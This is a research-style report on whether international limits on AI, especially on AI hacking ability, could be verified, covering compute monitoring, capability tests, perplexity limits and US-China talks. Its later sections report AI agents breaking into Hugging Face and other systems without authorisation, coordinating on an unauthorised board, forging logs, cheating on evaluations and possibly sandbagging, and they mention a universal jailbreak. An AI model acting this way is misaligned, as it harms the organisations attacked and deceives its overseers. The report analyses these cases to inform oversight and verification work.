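1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent. At Colossus 2 the same run would take up less than 1 per cent of the year, and 30 samples would catch it only about one time in five. Inspectors would need more than 400 to get back to 95 per cent.

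Re-running part of a computation may not always expose false work. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues sort these methods into six layers. Each could in principle answer all four questions by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat every layer in use. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

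| Method | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large sites are and roughly how powerful | In use |
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Possibly any violation | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Chip registry | Whether chips have gone missing | Possible, but needs an early start |
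| Slower links between groups of chips | That a site cannot easily join a large run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processor next to each chip | What the chip is doing | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Attestation built into chips | What the chip has done | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Devices that copy network traffic | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Not yet built for this purpose |
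| Re-running samples on a trusted cluster | Whether declared work is genuine | No trusted cluster yet, and some research problems unsolved |

Scher and Thiergart, who gave the estimate of less than two years, say that most of the methods they examined still need years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs new monitoring hardware in data centres and one data centre that both sides have verified. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in training methods and models that developers can train across many small sites. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

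The three reports agree on much, but they are not independent. Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both helped write the Oxford report. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development and so has a reason to want a halt to look verifiable. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but most of those solutions are still only proposals, and no hostile government has tried to defeat them.

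Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors can walk through a data centre and read the code, they rely less on specialised chips. But Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that governments refuse arms control mainly because of what inspectors would learn. The methods that are ready now are either intrusive or unreliable, and the ones designed to protect secrets are mostly not ready yet.

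### Fewer chips every year

Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods make AI about three times more efficient annually. If the same rate applies to training, the run that needs 29,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 next year and about 3,200 the year after. By then it would use between 4 and 5 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital. Harack and colleagues allow five years for building a verification system, and after five years the run would need only about 120 chips.

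Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the computing needed halves every six to eight months, though they do not all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* starts from the falling cost of running models, while Epoch AI's eight-month figure is for training.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured training directly and found slower progress. They trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times more efficient each year, and at that rate the run would still need about 8,000 chips after two years. But their largest experiments used a ten-millionth of the computing in a run of 10²⁶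 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones, so small experiments may understate the gains in large runs.

All these estimates use data from before 2026, and progress now looks faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster.

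The number of chips needed is not necessarily falling seven times faster, because OpenAI's newer models may have used more computing as well as better methods, and the loss figures combine the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining, so its recent pace may not last. Even so, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the general speed-up in AI research. If efficiency now improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, two years would cut the 29,000 chips to about 800.

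Negotiators could lower the limit each year to keep pace. But a lower limit covers more data centres, and eventually universities and ordinary companies, so monitoring becomes more expensive and more intrusive. Baker and colleagues conclude that an agreement probably cannot hold back a particular level of ability for ever. They think verification should instead cover the most advanced models of the day, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become widespread. The shrinking training run calculated above matters less for this goal than for a permanent ban, because developers at the frontier tend to use the savings to train something better, and their runs have kept growing.

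### Gains outside the main training run

Developers can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not capture the effect of this stage. A limit on total training compute would cover reinforcement learning if the agreement explicitly included it and inspectors could add up the compute used in every stage.

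Such a limit would still miss gains from inference. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, which uses more computing but requires no new training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time developers started to use both more inference and more reinforcement learning. To cover inference, inspectors would have to monitor data centres that run models as well as those that train them. The limit also depends on training compute being a fair guide to the abilities governments are worried about, which is far from certain for hacking.

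Once a model is trained, it no longer needs the large site. Someone can copy it in minutes and run it on a small number of chips. Baker and colleagues describe methods that apply to thousands of chips working for months, and they concede that a leading model might be dangerous on a much smaller scale. Encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can read them could address this, but not for models whose weights are already public.

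Civilian and military users may also share the same machines. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to serve many customers, and a single data centre can train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence on the same day. Inspectors would not need to tell these uses apart to enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but they would be working inside a building where some of the computing is secret.

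### Better monitoring is also better spying

Daley sees that overlap as the central difficulty. His example is a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not promise to limit them. He argues that even this agreement could set off a feedback loop.

To check a declared run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would show how fast the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis and which sites do national-security work. AI makes this problem worse because software that is good at spotting a hidden run is also good at finding secrets in harmless-looking data. Routine reports, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.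 The monitor could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI.

A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the fear of spying worse. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's condition, L(t) < S, better analysis lets a monitor reach the necessary transparency t with less data, but each piece of data reduces the other side's security more. Daley argues that this added loss of security can outweigh the benefit of needing less data, in which case a technically better monitor makes agreement less likely.

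Leading AI companies already make this kind of calculation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was given access to Anthropic's confidential evidence about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A rival government could expect to see less than an evaluator the company had invited in. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but OpenAI published them anyway because it considered shared safety measures more urgent. As the condition predicts, disclosure is possible when the disclosing party expects enough in return.

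No AI agreement exists on which to test Daley's argument, and he does not estimate how strong any of the effects are. Some of the methods above are designed to weaken those effects. A trusted cluster could take in a whole model and output only "pass" or "fail", much as the sensor in the 1987 missile treaty showed whether a missile was of the banned type and little else. Daley wants all monitoring to work like this, and wants the inspected side to be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown these protections would work against a hostile state. Such safeguards also cannot stop intelligence agencies from combining the results with what they learn elsewhere. He expects his proposals to slow the loop but not break it.

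The tests Daley wants before negotiations would show how serious the problem is. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. That is far too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of testing that experts repeat as the technology changes.

### Is it a mistake to count chips at all?

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole approach rests on a "category error". They argue that counting and capping is a method for weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through their industrial bases. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. Countries compete in chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and in their view "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings". They expect China to cheat and the United States to comply. (Claude largely wrote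 the section that contains this argument, they disclose, from ideas that one of them had discussed with it.)

Dodge and Hochberg's example is a good argument against a rule on how people use AI. It is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors can measure the computing without knowing what the model will do. Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips and cloud services, which also work only if officials can find out where the chips go and who uses them. If smuggling makes a chip registry hopeless, it undermines export controls too.

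Their objection is stronger on what governments would give up. A missile cap restricts a weapon, but a cap on training would also restrict medicine, software and much of the economy. Governments would therefore gain less from such a deal, and S in the condition would be smaller. Better verification does not change that, though governments would give up less if the limit were high enough to affect only a few companies.

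In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, the place of AI computing depends on the rule. A rule on military AI would put it in the dead zone with cyber weapons, but a rule on all very large training runs would only require inspectors to tell a large run from other computing. That is closer to the position of warships and aircraft, which were widely used but easy to recognise, and which states have sometimes managed to limit. Daley similarly puts AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Satellite images make data centre buildings recognisable, as warships were, but what goes on inside them is still hard to recognise without monitoring equipment that engineers have yet to build.

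This more favourable position may not last. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets as armies adapted them for war, but AI training is likely to become harder to distinguish from other computing. As a given training run comes to need fewer chips, it will look more like the work in any company's data centre.

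## Can a limit be drawn around AI hacking ability itself?

Even if inspectors could count every chip and add up every training run, they would know how much computing went into a model, but not whether it could break into a power company. A government that fears AI hackers might therefore prefer a rule against building or releasing any model that hacks better than an agreed level.

### Why computing power is a poor guide to hacking skill

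A model's hacking skill can change a lot while its training compute hardly changes. In spring 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The later snapshot completed a simulated break-in twice as often as the earlier one. A limit on the size of training runs would probably have treated the two as a single model.

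The owner can also improve a model's hacking after training by paying to run it for longer. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on a simulated attack, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

A developer also cannot easily leave hacking skill out of a model. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to patch it or exploit it, and much of that work is reading code closely and noticing where it fails, which a good programmer must also do well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two skills. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. These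 similar growth rates are what one would expect if one skill produced the other, though they do not prove that it does.

Developers have tried to separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge in biology. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing certain data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. To do the same for hacking, a developer would have to remove much of what the model knows about programming, and programming ability is one of the main things customers pay for.

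### How testers measure it

Testers use three main kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Each task tests one or two skills, such as taking apart a program without its source code. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must chain many such steps, as a real intruder would. The third kind uses flaws in real software, either known ones that the model must turn into exploits or unknown ones that it must find.

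Finding unknown software flaws is the most convincing test of a model's hacking ability, because nobody can have leaked the answers. But it measures that ability poorly. Once the manufacturer patches the flaws, testers cannot give the same exercise to the next model, and a model that finds nothing may have searched software with few flaws to find.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first two methods. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling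 Tower", which is set at an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

In May AISI published results for the newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range three times.

The ranges were easy targets in that they had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulations by Balassone and colleagues, which included AI defenders, suggest that success depends heavily on how well a network is divided into separate parts.

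Models have since become more capable, and AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same month AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a victim through software it trusts. A treaty on hacking ability would require measuring what a model can do when asked, whereas this result concerns what a model does unprompted.

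### What a treaty threshold would need

A limit on hacking ability needs a numerical threshold, and small choices in testing can decide which side of it a model falls on. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent on the hardest tasks. A few weeks later, Digital Today reported that it scored 68.6 per cent in AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5. The sets of tasks may have differed, but a treaty with its limit at 70 per cent would have banned Mythos Preview on the first score and allowed it on the second.

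The negotiators would also have to agree on how many tokens a model may use during a test. AISI caps most of its capture-the-flag comparisons at 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Governments can't measure how far the leading models exceed a limit with a test those models pass completely, so the parties would need to agree on new tests every few months.

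A low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a model finishes a given attack once in ten attempts, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 20 similar networks will then get through at least one with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. Real defenders would notice some of the failures, which the calculation ignores, but an attacker working from rented servers may not care.

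The tests would have to be secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. This secrecy is difficult to maintain between rival governments. If the model runs on its owner's computers, the owner sees the tasks, so inspectors can use them only once. If it runs on the inspectors' computers, the owner has to hand over the weights. A cluster that both sides have checked, of the kind proposed for verifying training runs, could hold both the model and the tests and report only whether the model passed. Someone would still have to write the tests, and a government's best ones might reveal hacking techniques it wants to keep secret.

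Testers would also need the model to try its best. AI companies usually want high scores, and the familiar problem is that models break the rules to get them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found this in all five models it checked, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Testers can read the records of a run and throw out successes obtained by cheating. Under a treaty, though, the developer would want a low score, and a model that fails on purpose may leave a record that looks like a genuine failure. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Inspectors could also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, but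 they would need permission to alter the model.

Finally, inspectors would need to see models before release. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with models it had tested since 2023. AISI had this access because Anthropic agreed to it. A treaty would have to make such access compulsory and require repeated tests as training continued. It would also have to cover models that a government trains for its own intelligence service and never intends to release, and inspectors would first have to know that those models exist.

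Testing can also do harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment. Because of this risk, a government might reasonably refuse to let a rival's inspectors run such a test on its territory.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A more general measure might avoid some of these difficulties. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

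Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. For each token of a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, average these over the whole text and reverse the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives OpenAI's figures on a fixed sample of its own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent, and the recent model about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent.

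A perplexity limit is attractive for a treaty because nobody has to list dangerous skills in advance or write hacking tasks. Pachocki also sees a link to hacking, writing that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. But the link does not hold for earlier models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In roughly the same period, the leading models went from struggling with beginners' hacking tasks to completing some that need an expert, and a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

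Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The first is that perplexity does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

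Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. Anyone would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data. Governments would then need the intrusive inspections that a simple number was supposed to avoid.

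Comparing different companies' models is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 1,000 on it. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

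The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The shift would also undermine a limit meant to curb hacking, because practice on coding tasks is a good way to improve a model's hacking ability.

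Kaplan would track perplexity alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity is an incomplete measure but would still adopt a limit on it if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that companies will keep discovering better training methods that the agreement bars them from using. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once.

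These proposals are meant to pace AI in general, and they may be good enough for that. As a limit on hacking, perplexity has the same weakness as training compute, because it measures something that contributes to hacking skill rather than the skill itself. Measuring perplexity also requires access to the unreleased model, whereas a data centre is at least visible by satellite.

### A capability that consists only of knowledge

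On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, in tests of unreleased models, they had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They reported them to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

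An exploit is a file that works against a particular product, whereas a mathematical weakness may affect every system that uses the same cryptography, and someone who understands it can carry it in their head. Inspectors who had counted every chip at both companies would have known that the models existed, but not what the models had found.

Outsiders learned of the weaknesses only because the companies and the government chose to announce them. The government went first, issuing notices on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Other governments have little evidence for judging which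 description is more accurate.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures. The other attacked a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the first was easy to check because the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack speeds up a calculation that is still impractical, so experts have to examine the argument instead. Even a computer-checked proof helps only if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

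So the companies could prove their December findings to everyone only by giving everyone the attack. Publishing a hash, as Anthropic did in April for unpatched software flaws, would at least let them show later what they already knew, but their joint statement does not include one. A hash also would not reveal whether anyone else has made the same discovery. The two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". An intelligence agency that made the discovery first would have good reason to keep it secret.

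The response to the discovery also did not involve limiting who holds it. The US government told organisations to move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own move, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Like a software patch, the change will disable even the copies of the attack that nobody knows about, but it will take much longer.

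### How long a limit on the best models would last

A limit on the leading companies would hold back only the models that outsiders cannot download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no inspector can recall them. Restricting the best closed models can therefore keep an ability from everyone else for, at most, roughly as long as an open-weight model takes to catch up.

That delay is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a gap of four to seven months means the longest tasks open models can handle are about a third to just over half as long as those the best closed models can.

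Results on "The Last Ones" give a similar picture:

| Model | Published | Who could use it | Finished runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Selected partners | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Selected partners | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The public, through OpenAI | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Anyone, once its weights were released | 1 |

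Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished the range. It did so about three and a half months after Anthropic announced the first model to finish the range, though less reliably than Anthropic's model.

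The gap was wider on harder tasks. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models and could not complete the most difficult stages of building an exploit, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Users can also remove any safeguards an open model has, because they control their own copy.

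The estimates depend on AISI's own tests, which involve few defended systems. The lag could lengthen if the leading companies kept more of their models private, or if an agreement included the makers of open models. But those makers would have to stop publishing before their models reached the limit, and few are likely to accept that while rivals sell better models.

### Giving defenders a head start

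Staged access comes closest to a working control on AI hacking ability. A developer lets defenders use a new model first, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defensive partners under Project Glasswing, as Airbus Protect (2026) describes. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show what defenders can do with that lead time. In September OpenAI did something similar with Astra, offering the model broadly but at first restricting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

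The method is based on the assumption that AI hacking ability will spread, and it is meant to reduce what attackers can do with that ability. No one has to define a safe level of ability, and a flaw that defenders fix stays fixed whichever model an attacker uses later.

One company's restraint gains little time if its competitors do not share it. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI found GPT-5.5 about as good at hacking, and OpenAI was already offering it to the public, relying on safeguards to stop misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past the safeguards on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked.

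Defenders may also be too slow to use the time they get. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell security products or AI models, but AISI's figures for open models imply a similar deadline. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within weeks, but few water utilities can update their systems that fast.

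Staged access would be hard to turn into an agreement between rivals because the developer decides who counts as a defender. So far the leading developers are American and have consulted their own government first. To Beijing, a period when only selected partners can use the best hacking model looks much like a period of exclusive American access. China could ask for its power companies to have access too, but an American developer could not be sure that they used it only for defence.

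## What agreements on AI-enabled cyber attack have been proposed?

AI companies that hold back their best hacking models gain only a few months before others catch up, so a longer delay would require an agreement between governments. The United States and China matter most because their companies make the leading models. In 2026 the two governments began official talks on AI, with cyber attacks high on the American agenda, but by early December they had not agreed on any limits.

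### From Beijing to Shenzhen

An earlier meeting between American and Chinese officials, in Geneva in 2024, had gone badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

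President Trump and President Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman saying they would launch a dialogue between the two governments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised a modest dialogue, in which officials and engineers would compare technical practices on shared dangers such as cyber attacks and leave out export controls and open-source policy. That would have avoided a repeat of Geneva, but it also asked China to drop the subject it cared about most.

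In early September, a source told Reuters that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyber attacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information (The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*). Washington was also worried that a Chinese company would soon have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Japanese newspaper's report on the preparations, which said that China again wanted to talk about chips.

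Of the ideas raised in the talks, self-policing by AI developers came closest to a way of checking who was attacking whom. Developers in both countries could catch more attackers by warning each other about suspicious accounts and servers. This might work well against criminals, but developers would still be reluctant to expose their own governments' hackers, and they could not see what anyone does with open-weight models.

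The talks took place that month as part of a round of trade negotiations in New York. US negotiators, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

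Holding AI talks inside trade talks makes it easier for China to ask for chips in return for promises about safety. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States should reject any such bargain. The difficulty of verification is another reason to reject it. China could count the chips as they arrived, but the United States would have few ways to check whether China was keeping its promises, and could not take the chips back if China broke its word.

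Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next session in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions the idea of laboratories policing themselves.

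The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group of officers on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to the Chinese defence ministry's announcement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

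The dialogue and the channel do not restrain either country's AI development and include no means of verification, so Lonergan does not count them as arms control.

Bessent set out more ambitious plans on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue listed no such topics.

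Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua does not mention military AI. The two sides may have chosen to publicise different parts of the conversation. But if only one government has described a commitment in public, it will struggle to accuse the other of breaking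 it.

Neither account mentions the incident channel or whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a wider disagreement at the same summit. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Attacks that no government ordered

The main practical result of these talks is the incident channel, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of what it would have to handle. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR found the following month that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The Jerusalem Post adds that they forged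 logs to hide what they had done.

OpenAI's models have also got into systems abroad. In spring 2026 a group of agents took over a German website and used it as a noticeboard for other agents. In June, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model in training entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health-insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened records tied to individual patients.

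Suppose the agents had chosen a Chinese power company instead. Its investigators would have traced the intruders to computers in the United States and found a large, coordinated group covering its tracks, which is much what an American intelligence operation would look like. Investigators of a cyber attack normally try to work out which government was behind it, but no government would have been behind this one.

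The best evidence for that answer would be OpenAI's records of what it had told the agents to do. In the Hugging Face case, the source of the attack became clear only after the two companies, which could contact each other directly, compared their findings. An alert to China would have to go through more people. The developer would have to notice the problem and tell its government, which would have to judge it serious enough to report. Chinese officials would then have to reach the victim, ideally before anyone retaliated.

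The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what either side must do after an alert, or what counts as an incident. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not said what counts as an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

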